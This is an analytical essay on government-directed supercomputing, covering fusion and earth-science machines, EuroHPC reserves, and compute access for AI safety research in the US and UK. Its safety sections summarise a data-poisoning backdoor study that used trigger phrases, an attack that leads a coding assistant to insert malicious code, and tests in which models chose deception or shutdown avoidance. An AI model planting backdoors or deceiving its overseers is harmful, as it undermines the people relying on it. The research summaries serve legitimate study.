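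The United States appears never to have built the National Strategic Computing Reserve. In August 2024, 20 experts, mostly from government, held a tabletop exercise on a gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and a volcanic eruption in Washington state. IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025) calls this the reserve's first such exercise. The plan for the reserve had called for annual exercises nearly three years earlier. In *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, Cohen and Patel (2024) wrote that the reserve was "not yet an operational entity". The experts still hadn't settled how serious a crisis must be to activate it, or whether it should support only research or also help with decisions such as evacuation routes.

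Their biggest worry was legal authority. Agencies can solve technical problems fairly quickly, but getting permission to share machines or data can take months and may require an act of Congress or a presidential order. The consortium had avoided much of this problem because its members joined voluntarily.

In March 2025 the government held a workshop on tools for making decisions in a crisis. On its web page for the event, the SCI Institute still described what the reserve "will" provide. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, says the reserve's pilot office exists "to envision a pathway" to rapid access, and lists no activity after that workshop.

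### Missions without a deadline

Some of what worked in 2020 would work just as well for fusion or new materials. Short proposals and a standing review system don't depend on an emergency. Preparing data and software should be easier for a long mission because there is more time. PRACE's insistence on laboratory tests is probably the most useful rule to copy. A panel allocating time for materials research could ask each team who will make and test the material it predicts, and turn down teams with no answer.

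The six-month limit is harder to transfer. It suited a pandemic, but in fusion it would favour small improvements over the work a power plant most needs. The Genesis programme's early reviews fit fusion better because they don't require a finished result.

Goodwill won't last either. In 2020, reviewers and technical staff took on extra work for a cause they believed in, and other users put up with delays they expected to end. Participants in the 2024 exercise doubted that a permanent reserve could attract the same enthusiasm. A government that wants to maintain emergency speed for ten years will have to pay for the staff.

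Most importantly, nobody had to cut back the pandemic effort. Cohen and Patel report that it wound down gradually as applications dwindled. A fusion effort won't shrink this way, because researchers will keep applying for free machine time as long as a government offers it. Other users, who only lent their hours in 2020, would lose them permanently. A government can limit the damage by setting an end date, or by fixing a mission's share in advance, as NASA does with its reserve, so that other users know which hours they can't count on.

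## Machines built or reserved for chosen fields

Some governments have built a machine for one field, or promised a field a share of a machine's time for years ahead. The United States did this for fusion in 1974. Japan did it for earth science in 2002 and for five broader fields a decade later, and the European Union is now doing it for climate modelling and AI.

### A fusion centre that outgrew fusion

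The 1973 oil crisis led the US to look for new sources of energy. Fusion was one candidate, but simulating the plasma inside a reactor took more computing power than fusion researchers had. NERSC's *Our Roots* describes how Alvin Trivelpiece, deputy director of the Atomic Energy Commission's fusion programme, asked for proposals for a centre that would give these researchers computers comparable to those of the weapons designers. The commission chose the laboratory at Livermore, California. The centre opened in 1974 with an almost obsolete computer borrowed from the laboratory's weapons programme.

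The commission's fusion division managed the centre itself, according to Physics Today's *AEC plans computer center for fusion* (1974), and at first only fusion researchers could use it. Users filled its second machine so quickly that the centre had to buy extra time from Berkeley (NERSC, 2014).

For nine years, only fusion researchers used the machines. In 1983 the centre gave 5% of its computing time to the other sciences that the energy department supported, and by 1990 it served so many of them that it dropped "fusion" from its name and became NERSC. By 2003 it had more than 4,000 users, who requested three times as many hours as were available.

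Fifty years later, nobody has a fusion power plant, and it's hard to say how much the early simulations helped. The clearest gains were in computing. Supercomputers in the 1970s came without software, so the centre's staff wrote a system that let many distant users work on a Cray-1 at the same time, and nine other centres adopted it. In 1986 the centre's network for fusion laboratories merged with one for particle physicists to form ESnet, which still connects the department's laboratories. The fusion researchers needed these tools first, though a general-purpose centre might have built them too.

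Today the department's programme managers award 80% of NERSC's time, according to NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*. ALCC gets 10%, and the director holds the other 10%. The managers work in six offices, including fusion, and give priority to research those offices already fund. NERSC's mission now depends more on who funds the science than on its subject. This largely avoids the mismatch between grants and computing time that Berger's group found at INCITE in 2008. Outsiders can still apply, but must show that one of the offices is interested in their work.

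### The Earth Simulator

Japan's national agencies for space, atomic energy and marine science developed the Earth Simulator to study global warming and movements of the Earth's crust, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Earth Simulator*. The machine began operating in March 2002. It was about five times as fast as any other computer in the world and ranked first in five consecutive international rankings of computer speed.

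The climate modeller Seita Emori explained in *Lessons learned from the use of the Earth Simulator* that the field wanted such a machine because projecting climate change requires many runs of the same model, some to test it against the past and others to try different futures. Emori's project needed to simulate thousands of years in total within two or three years. Even 2,000 simulated years would mean running about two a day for three years, which is hard to plan if computing time depends on winning a competition each spring. The model later contributed projections to the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

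The marine science agency, JAMSTEC, ran the Earth Simulator. According to JAMSTEC's *Earth Simulator(ES1) System Overview*, one committee defined the mission and another selected projects from open calls. The mission was loose from the start. In the machine's first year, users won two of the main Gordon Bell awards for supercomputing, one for simulating the global atmosphere and the other for simulating fusion. A JAMSTEC list of projects for 2005 includes nine on the solid Earth and 22 "epoch-making" ones on subjects such as rocket engines, carbon nanotubes and elementary particles.

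By 2014 JAMSTEC had narrowed its open call to earth science, including climate and natural disasters, but it still accepted some other work. Its 2022 rules, in *Earth Simulator Resource Allocation*, include a track for research that doesn't directly relate to the agency's plans. They initially allot 20% of the machine to JAMSTEC's own projects and 10% to outside proposals.

One likely reason for the narrower call is that physicists and engineers had a faster machine available. The K computer, a general-purpose national machine, opened to users in 2012. It could do 10 petaflops, about 76 times the second Earth Simulator's peak of 131 teraflops (JAMSTEC, 2010). Earth scientists wanted K too, and JAMSTEC led their share of it. A field with its own machine can count on getting time, but it may need a different machine within a few years.

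The hardware also restricted who could use the Earth Simulator well. Its vector processors apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. This suits a weather model, which repeats the same calculation for every cell of the atmosphere, but a program full of branches and exceptions gains little. NERSC signed an agreement to test which of its users' programs would run well on the machine, and warned that some might need new approaches. The third Earth Simulator, from 2015, also used vector chips. In *Promote the use of the Earth Simulator*, Kai, Saito and Uehara describe measures to get more use out of it, including adding a low-priority queue and letting small jobs fill the gaps. The fourth, in 2021, combined vector chips with ordinary processors and GPUs.

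### Five fields for the K computer

Japan planned the K computer for a wider range of fields. A committee of MEXT, the science ministry, met 16 times between 2008 and 2010 to choose five "strategic fields" in which it expected large social or scientific breakthroughs. They were medicine and drugs, new materials and energy, natural disasters and climate, manufacturing, and the origin of matter and the universe. The ministry then chose institutions to lead each field and set 25 research goals. The ministry describes this process in a 2015 account published by Japan's Cabinet Office.

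The ministry spent ¥12.3 billion on the programme over five years, or about ¥490 million for each goal. The money paid for research, training and support staff, so the teams had people as well as computing time, unlike the winners of Britain's AIRR calls. The account doesn't give the share of K's hours that the five fields received, so it can't be used to work out what other users gave up. But demand from outside the programme was strong. When the ministry opened K to general applications in 2012, companies asked for more than four times the time available to them, according to another set of slides from Japan's Cabinet Office.

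The ministry's best industrial example is car design. Engineers test the airflow around a new car in a wind tunnel, because ordinary simulations divide the air into cells too large to capture small changes in drag. On K, researchers raised the number of cells from 35 million to 2.3 billion and came within 1% to 2% of the wind tunnel's results. Companies had joined the project at the start and paid for the wind-tunnel tests. The ministry forecast that simulation could replace ¥1.2 billion of testing for each car model at a cost of ¥30 million.

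A cancer project went less smoothly. By its second year, researchers had simulated how tightly about 300 compounds would bind to a protein involved in cancer and picked 11, which drug companies spent several months making. Laboratory tests showed that blocking the protein caused side effects, so the team gave up on that protein. The team also realised it had paid too little attention to how the protein changes shape in water. It improved the method, chose a different protein, and by 2015 had one new compound and one antibody in preclinical tests. The ministry presents this as productive trial and error, which is fair, but turning a compound at that stage into a medicine still takes many years, with many failures likely along the way.

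Official evaluations don't settle whether the five fields were good choices. The April 2013 evaluation covered the building of K and the software written for it. The evaluators praised the early completion and the world ranking, but asked for better technical foresight next time because the design had changed midway. K was going to include vector processors until two of its three manufacturers pulled out in 2009. The ministry scheduled a separate evaluation of the strategic programme for 2015 and 2016, to be based on how many of the 25 goals the teams had met and whether each field had built up a research network. A programme could do well on both measures even if astronomers or car makers outside it would have made better use of the computing time.

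MEXT's review sheet for national supercomputing, *令和4年度行政事業レビューシート* (2023), takes its evidence from a database of publications. It lists the programme as starting in 2006, with no planned end.

The ministry changed its approach to hardware for K's successor, Fugaku. Okaya (2021) notes in *From K to Fugaku* that K's chips used a design that wasn't popular worldwide. For Fugaku, the ministry adopted "co-design", in which engineers develop the chip together with the programs it will run. Several years before the machine opened, the ministry fixed nine priority issues and picked a target program for each. The issues covered health, disasters, energy, manufacturing and basic science, much like K's five fields. The ministry therefore kept to its mission, though such a broad mission would have been hard to depart from. The breadth also benefited the hardware, since a chip that runs nine very different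 programs well will probably suit many others. When the pandemic arrived, Fugaku was useful for both drug screening and airflow studies.

### Europe's growing reserves

PRACE, the partnership behind Europe's pandemic fast track, began choosing projects by peer review in 2010. EuroHPC, an EU body that buys supercomputers together with member countries, took over the reviews at the end of 2022, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

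EuroHPC allocates only part of each machine's time, and the host countries allocate the rest. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), EuroHPC's share of the hours matches the EU's share of the cost, up to half of a top machine or 35% of a mid-sized one. The regulation makes peer review the "guiding principle" for free access, but it also requires EuroHPC's board to write separate rules for strategic projects and allows direct access for emergencies, security and defence. In 2021 EuroHPC expected to use the strategic exception for "a small percentage" of the time.

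The first beneficiary was Destination Earth, an EU project with a budget of about €500 million to build a detailed digital replica of the planet. In the *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024), the board gave it 5% of EuroHPC's time on five machines until the end of 2026. That is half of what the board may give to all strategic projects, and Destination Earth can use the other half as long as nobody else claims it. Since EuroHPC has at most half of each machine's time, the guaranteed 5% is no more than 2.5% of the machine's total time.

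Between 2023 and 2025 the project used about 10.6 million node hours, according to figures in Wood's *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*. EuroHPC JU (2025) reports that it awarded more than 145 million node hours to all users over five years. The project's use equals about 7% of that total, although the periods differ and the node hours come from different kinds of machine.

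Destination Earth launched its first two digital twins, one for climate and one for extreme weather, in June 2024. Its simulations show cloud systems across the globe at a resolution of 5 kilometres, and in 2025 it was a finalist for the Gordon Bell climate prize. ECMWF, Europe's weather forecasting centre, helps to run the project. Its paper *Harnessing EuroHPC to build digital twins of the Earth* says that only strategic access made this work possible. ECMWF benefits from that access, but the claim is plausible, because a service that has to produce simulations regularly can't stop for a year when reviewers prefer other proposals.

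The board kept some control over the reserve. It can cut the share if the project doesn't use it, and each award lasts about two years. The award has never lapsed, however. The board first made it in November 2022, renewed it in 2024, and endorsed access for 2027 and 2028 in October 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*.

The reserves for AI are much larger. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) sets aside up to 30% of EuroHPC's time for AI start-ups and other small AI firms, and up to 25% for scientific research that uses AI. With the 10% for strategic projects, that makes 65%, which could leave as little as 35% for everyone else. These are ceilings, so the real figure may be lower. Still, before the new tracks existed, EuroHPC JU had awarded only about 1 million of its 90 million node hours through its call for AI and data-intensive work. (Some AI projects may have won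 time in the general calls.)

The EU is adding machines as it adds missions, which should reduce the loss to other users, just as INCITE's users hardly noticed their smaller share in 2010. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 15 new AI-optimised supercomputers and one major upgrade. In January 2026 the Council of the EU extended EuroHPC's job to "gigafactories" through *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). These would have at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as EuroHPC's most powerful AI sites. Ordinary science has kept its place, and the regular call in 2026 was open to every field, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU's Regular Access call open for European researchers*.

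### What it costs to move a scientist

All these programmes assume that scientists will respond to what they are offered. The best measurement of how much they respond comes from medical research.

Most grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) go to topics that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also issues calls on topics of its own choosing. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied who applied to these targeted calls. For each call, Myers measured how similar a scientist's past work was to the topic. Scientists are more likely to apply when the topic is close to their own work and when the call offers more money, so comparing the two effects gives a price for distance. A simplified version of the reasoning is:

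$$\text{appeal of applying} = \alpha \ln(pM) - \beta d$$

Here $M$ is the size of the grant, $p$ is the chance of winning it, and $d$ is the distance between the topic and the scientist's past work. A generous call attracts more rivals, which lowers $p$, and Myers's model allows for this. If $d$ grows by one unit, the expected money, $pM$, must grow by a factor of $e^{\beta/\alpha}$ to keep the call equally attractive.

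That factor was about four in a 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change of direction, took an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The published paper's abstract describes the cost only as substantial.

Myers also estimated the grants' productivity and found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. In the draft, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research had been about equal.

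The fourfold figure shouldn't be applied directly to supercomputers. At a little over £1 per GPU hour, $1 million would buy very roughly 700,000 hours on Isambard-AI, or half of the largest award in UKRI's 2026 call. But GPU hours don't provide the people or software that a new field requires, so machine time is probably less effective than money at changing what people work on.

Other differences suggest the opposite. Moving into a new area of biology can require new animals, equipment and samples, whereas a plasma physicist may reuse much of the same software to model a star. Myers also studied individual calls for grants, whereas a machine that serves one field for ten years gives students time to train in that field without having to leave an earlier career.

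Even so, Myers's result is a reason to expect that free computing time will mostly attract people already close to the chosen field.

### Why some missions last longer than others

NERSC became less dedicated to fusion because its owner, the energy department, was also responsible for other sciences. Once the department had paid for a large computer, its chemists and particle physicists had a reasonable claim to some of it. JAMSTEC mainly studies the ocean and the Earth, so it could open its machine to work on rocket engines for a few years and then return it to its original purpose. Destination Earth's share has lasted because the regulation names the project as strategic. From these few cases, a narrow mission seems safest when its operator has no other mission or when a law protects it.

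Drift isn't necessarily a failure. If the hours moved from fusion to chemistry in 1983 were more useful there, the department was right to move them. Japan's five fields covered most of what people do with supercomputers, which prevented drift but also meant that choosing them did little to steer how the machines were used.

Broad labels also make it easy to rename existing work. The institutions that led K's fields included Japan's national observatory and its particle physics laboratory, which would have studied astronomy and particle physics under any policy. EuroHPC's rules give researchers a stronger incentive to relabel their work. A chemist who applies through the regular call waits about four months for a decision. The *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) offers access within a month to research that relies on AI models in its workflow, and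 makes awards in the order applications arrive. The awards last only six months, but many chemists could add an AI step to their simulations to get a quicker decision. The added step would improve only some of their research.

Choosing hardware to suit a field restricts a machine's use more firmly than labelling the machine for that field. A committee can reconsider a reserved share at its next meeting, but the chips stay for five years or more. Europe's AI-optimised machines may repeat the Earth Simulator's experience, because chips built for the low-precision arithmetic of AI training can be a poor match for simulations that need 64-bit numbers.

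Stable access is the strongest argument for choosing a field in advance. K's cancer team could fail with its first protein and try another because it had five years. With a single one-year award, the project might have ended at that failure. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) offers some support from a national survey that presented academics with hypothetical grants and varied the terms at random. Longer grants reduced the emphasis on speed and made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks. The survey didn't test how academics behave with real grants. Stable access also doesn't require a chosen field, since INCITE renews multi-year projects on any subject.

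### Did the choice of field make the difference?

None of the four cases can show that choosing a field caused the results that followed. Governments tended to pick fields that were already strong, computers were improving quickly for everyone, and K's teams received money as well as computing time. No country similar to Japan built the same machine and let anyone compete for time on it, so K's results have no direct comparison. Most of the accounts of success come from the organisations that ran the programmes.

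The cases are better evidence about how institutions behave, because dates and shares are recorded. One fusion computing centre became a general one within 16 years, and one two-year reserve was renewed twice.

UKRI's 2026 call could provide better evidence about results. If it uses its lotteries, chance will decide which of several similar teams get computing hours, and anyone who compares those teams a few years later can estimate what the hours added. But every team in the draw will already be working on one of the listed subjects, such as fusion, so the comparison won't show whether a team in another field, such as astronomy, would have done more with the time.

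## Whether safety researchers gain or lose when missions are set

A government that wants public compute to support safety research can name safety as a theme and let researchers compete, or it can reserve hours for a body that does the research itself. The United States took the first approach when it launched the NAIRR pilot in 2024, and Britain took the second in 2025, when DSIT guaranteed the AI Security Institute time on AIRR. Both approaches respond to the worry that companies neglect some safety research. A new administration can lower a theme's priority by rewriting a call for proposals. A reserved share is harder to take away, but researchers outside the chosen body may never get any of it.

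### From first theme to last goal

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot of NAIRR. According to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024), the pilot would "initially" support research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, as well as uses of AI in healthcare and sustainability. The trade publication MeriTalk described the first call as inviting projects focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

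That phrase covers more than safety research. Protecting patients' records, for example, makes AI more secure and trustworthy but doesn't make a model easier to control. The pilot also had a branch for research that needs privacy protection, which was called NAIRR Secure but wasn't a safety programme.

In May 2024 the pilot gave computing time to its first 35 projects, 27 of them on machines funded by NSF and eight on the Department of Energy's. The department's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) gives no total for each theme, but it describes seven subjects. If a project counts only when its main aim is safety research in the sense used so far, one of the seven qualifies, the safety and security of language models. If privacy and data security also count, four do. The other three are mapping damage to permafrost, building a model for aquatic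 science and identifying crop pests.

The department picked these subjects to show the range of the awards, so neither one in seven nor four in seven is an estimate for all 35 projects. The difference between the two figures shows how much the answer depends on the counting rule. The theme was also loose, since a crop-pest project won computing time in a round that was supposed to focus on safe and trustworthy AI. A later call, as reproduced on the grants website Granted AI, included open-source tools and student training among its aims and allowed reviewers to consider other projects "secondarily".

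President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but NAIRR continued. By 2026 NSF listed four goals for it. The first was to speed up AI and the discoveries it makes possible, the next two were to train the workforce and expand capacity, and the last was to "advance AI interpretability, security and trust".

The word "safe" was gone, but interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, is a central part of safety research. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for more work on interpretability and control, so the new administration kept part of the field under another name. A topic's place on a list also doesn't set its share of computing time, so safety researchers could have received as many hours in fourth place as in first.

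### Two projects among hundreds

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights five research projects, two of which meet the narrower rule. In one, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting malicious code while its output still looked normal. They found that attackers could target the assistant itself as well as the software it writes.

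The other is the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which uses DeltaAI, a supercomputer in Illinois. It keeps large open-weight models running on shared GPUs. Researchers elsewhere can send instructions to record the numbers inside a model as it processes a sentence, or to change them and see how the answer differs. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't let customers do either. Sharing the models also saves compute, because universities don't each have to load their own copy of a model that may need many GPUs.

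The Fabric also shows why counting projects can mislead. It would appear as one award among hundreds, even if dozens of safety researchers used it. A small award for a safety project would also count as one, though the team might use very little of the machine.

Nobody has published the share of NAIRR's teams that do safety research. NSF counts more than 600 research teams in the first two years. Allen and Taufer give about 900 after two and a half years, but that figure includes educators as well as research teams.

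Companies that donated to the pilot also influenced what researchers could do with it. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, model testing and AI's effects on society, according to NSF. IBM contributed datasets for testing safety and trust. The pilot's theme did not oblige donors to support it, and Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety company, offered ten researchers access to its Claude model for work on climate change.

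NSF is now replacing the pilot with a permanent service, and its new operations centre is still working out how that service will run. NSF wants a "lean" organisation that is easy for start-ups and small businesses to use, as well as academics. It has not set a share of computing time for any of the four goals, so the centre could give safety researchers a lot of time or very little and still follow its instructions.

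### A guarantee of unknown size

The AI Security Institute's claim on Isambard-AI predates the DSIT guarantee. In 2023 the institute's forerunner, a government taskforce on advanced AI, helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up the machine. techUK (2024) summarises a progress report in which the taskforce said it would use Isambard-AI for safety research that needed more compute.

DSIT formally promised this in July 2025. The institute would use its time to evaluate foundation models, attack them to find weaknesses, and analyse risks from the most advanced systems. DSIT argued that the institute needed reliable computing in a trusted setting and the freedom to work independently.

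DSIT didn't publish the size of the share. On its website, the AI Security Institute advertises "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of compute, but that figure covers the whole of AIRR and a related supercomputing programme.

By a rough calculation, one per cent of Isambard-AI is about 470,000 GPU hours a year, which costs the public around £500,000. A tenth of the machine would be worth only about £5 million a year, compared with the institute's annual funding of £66 million. The hours may still matter a great deal to its research, because some experiments can't run without them, but they are unlikely to be the largest part of what the government spends on the institute.

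The guarantee may also run out. The *Isambard AI project description* lists the expected length of the machine's research phase as five years from December 2024, with an option to add a sixth. After that, the institute will need time on newer AIRR machines.

The institute has another advantage that GPU hours can't provide: AI companies let it test some models before release.

### What the hours produced

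The University of Bristol has published accounts of two safety studies linked to the institute. Both involved training language models from scratch, which few academics can afford.

The first tested how easily an attacker could tamper with a model by planting documents in its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote normally until it saw the trigger and then produced gibberish.

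Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In the study, 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, although 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training data. The team did not test whether the weakness would remain after the further training that companies give a model before release, so the study doesn't show that anyone could sabotage a commercial product this way.

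It's unclear how much of this work ran on Isambard-AI. The institute carried out the study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and Souly and colleagues thank the staff of two public machines, Isambard-AI and Baskerville in Birmingham. They used Baskerville for experiments on existing open models. Anthropic researchers designed and ran the main experiment, which involved 72 models, so it may have used the company's hardware. By the usual estimate, that experiment took about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which would be around 180,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI, or 0.4% of what the machine supplies in a year.

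The second study, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), came from Geodesic Research, an independent group funded by donors. It tested whether training data full of stories about dangerous AI makes a model behave worse. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions in each, one of which might involve deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

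| Training data | Harmful choices, main questions | Harmful choices, questions on unseen material |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and most of the benefit remained after the team trained the models further to act as assistants. But answering a question about a scenario is much easier than behaving well during a long task, and these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

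More compute would also have made the study more convincing. Each run took about 20,000 GPU hours, and Tice and colleagues did not have enough compute to repeat the runs with different random starting points. Without repeats, it's hard to tell how much of a small difference, such as the one between 45% and 51%, is due to chance. Training all four models twice more would take about 160,000 GPU hours, a third of 1% of Isambard-AI's annual supply. This project, at least, faced the shortage of compute described by people who worry about neglected research.

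The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* features both studies among ten examples from around 1,000 projects. In the university's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, the machine's director and the DSIT official responsible for AIRR also single out both studies. The university chose the ten examples for their interest, so they don't show what share of the hours goes to safety. But this attention probably makes the institute's reserve easier to defend when other users complain that they can't get time.

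### How outsiders get in

Outside researchers benefit from the institute's share. Geodesic wrote in a later paper, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), that the work was "made possible only by" the institute's decision to give it access to Isambard-AI. For the earlier study, Geodesic thanked Bristol's supercomputing centre and two other supporters, and one co-author worked at the institute.

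DSIT's roadmap does not require the institute to hold an open competition for these hours. The institute can therefore act quickly when it sees a promising project, but a good researcher whom nobody there knows may have no obvious way to ask for time. They could try AIRR's other routes, and Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three of these.

| Route | GPU hours per project | Who can get them |
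|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 over three months | Academics, companies and other UK organisations |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 over three months | Small and medium-sized UK organisations |
| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million over six or twelve months | UK researchers whose work fits the AI for Science fields |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to 1 million | Companies that the unit backs |
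| AI Security Institute | Not published | The institute and groups it chooses |

The Gateway route would cover half of one Geodesic run, and Rapid Access would cover one full run. Because the Geodesic study depended on comparing several models, a group repeating it would need AI Open Access, the themed call, whose listed fields do not include safety.

Safety research could still fit the call. The UK government includes new algorithms and software tools under AI for scientific discovery, and a method for finding faults in models might qualify. But the reviewers are other applicants, so many would be working on proteins, plasmas or materials and might know little about AI safety. Applicants also answer questions about ethics and responsible research, but these concern how a team conducts its project and don't give extra credit for working on AI safety.

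Organisations outside universities and industry can apply, but a project leader needs either a contract that lasts longer than the project or a substantial relationship with the organisation, and someone working alone on a short grant would struggle to meet that condition. An earlier call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, was stricter and accepted only groups from universities and public research bodies. A university safety team could have applied under fundamental AI research, one of the call's subjects, but Geodesic could not have led a bid.

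Start-ups that sell tools for checking AI systems could also ask for compute hours from Sovereign AI, which lists "trust & assurance" among its focus areas. They would have to show how they could grow, and that requirement suits products better than research that a company would give away or that might embarrass its customers.

In the United States, the Genesis challenges are goals in science, energy and security, so safety research would mostly have to be done within projects that pursue those goals. A team that builds a model to help run nuclear reactors, for instance, has to show that the model is reliable. Small groups would also find it hard to apply in time. Allen and Taufer point out that the first deadline for the Genesis grants came about six weeks after the call opened, which may favour institutions that already have teams, partners and administrators.

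None of this proves that safety researchers lost compute hours when Britain chose its science themes. They might have done no better in a competition open to every subject, where they would also have competed with climate scientists and astronomers. But the themes do make it more important for them to have a contact at the institute.

### Grants that come with compute

The institute also supports outside researchers in a way that avoids some of these problems. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promised grants of up to £1 million each and up to £5 million in total cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Partners included Anthropic, Canada's AI safety institute and several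 charities. By February 2026 the institute had chosen 60 projects, and total funding had grown from over £15 million to £27 million.

Each grant can pay for staff, which an AIRR award cannot, and a team that wins a grant is less likely to lack compute. Grantees abroad could also use the credits, whereas AIRR's open calls are for researchers based in the UK.

But £5 million buys little computing time at commercial prices. If a GPU hour cost £3, the credits would buy about 1.7 million hours, less than 4% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, to be shared among the projects that need them. The credits also come from Amazon, which has a large investment in Anthropic, and some safety researchers will want to criticise Anthropic's models. The institute helps choose the projects, which gives those researchers some protection, but Amazon can still decline to renew its offer.

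The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has given outside safety researchers free time on a GPU cluster without relying on a government programme. Applicants don't have to present their work as materials science or explain how it serves an industrial strategy, and a new president can't remove safety from the cluster's goals. But the cluster depends on donors, who can also change their priorities, and the non-profit's view of which risks matter affects who gets time.

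Researchers combine these sources. For its 2026 paper on midtraining, Geodesic used the institute's hours on Isambard-AI, money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models. If the institute had withdrawn the hours, the money and credits would not easily have replaced them.

### Which arrangement has lasted better

The British guarantee looks more durable so far than NAIRR's safety theme, which was a leading focus for about a year. The AI Security Institute began under a Conservative government and kept its connection to Isambard-AI when Labour took over in 2024. DSIT gave it a dedicated share a year later, and outside researchers were still crediting the institute for access in September 2026. But NAIRR went through a sharper political change, and the formal British guarantee is less than 18 months old. Keir Starmer's government,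 which made the guarantee, left office in 2026.

Guaranteeing compute to an institution also doesn't fix what it studies. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The science secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute still researches how to control AI systems and make them behave as intended. But if a minister told it to work only on cybercrime, it could keep every GPU hour while most safety researchers lost their access. A theme would at least make such a change visible in the next call for proposals.

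NAIRR's record is also easier to check. Its website describes individual projects, so anyone with a clear counting rule could estimate how many do safety research, although they would need each project's hours to work out safety research's share of the computing. Nobody outside the British government can make that estimate for the institute. Without its total hours, the share it passed to other groups and the number of requests it refused, outsiders cannot tell whether Britain's approach helped safety researchers as a whole or only a few well-connected teams. The institute could publish all three figures every year without revealing which dangerous abilities it was testing for.

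## Whether steering spreads or concentrates capability

One award can spread capability and concentrate it at the same time. Giving 500,000 GPU hours to a small British AI company slightly narrows its gap with OpenAI, but it also uses hours that could have gone to fifty small university projects, and it does nothing for researchers in Kenya. The effect therefore depends on which groups are compared: companies and everyone else, large and small users of the same public machine, or rich and poor countries.

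### How far ahead the companies are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and companies and universities collaborated on five. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together account for 42. The models come from a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, which selects them for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation. A large computing budget helps a model qualify, so the list is a better guide to who builds leading models than to who does good research.

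Companies also own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that their share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew quickly too, by a factor of 1.8 a year, but private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. At those rates, the ratio of private to public capacity rises by half every year:

$$\frac{2.7}{1.8} = 1.5$$

DSIT's plan to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030 sounds like an attempt to catch up. Spread over five years, however, it works out at

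$$20^{1/5} \approx 1.8 \text{ times a year}$$

which is the rate at which public capacity was already growing worldwide. If companies keep to their own rate, the AIRR of 2030 will be much bigger than today's and further behind them.

### A whole year of Isambard-AI

If the British government cancelled every other project on Isambard-AI and gave the machine to one team for a year, the team could train a model using about $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations, with the chips running at 40% of their peak speed. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for Chinese companies using chips with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. At those rates, the total would be between $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ and $5.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

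Even so, the total is surprisingly close to what some leading models need. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article mainly about how AI companies could agree to limit their progress, and was reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification that backslashN passed on to an online forum in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Someone replied in the same thread that the largest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

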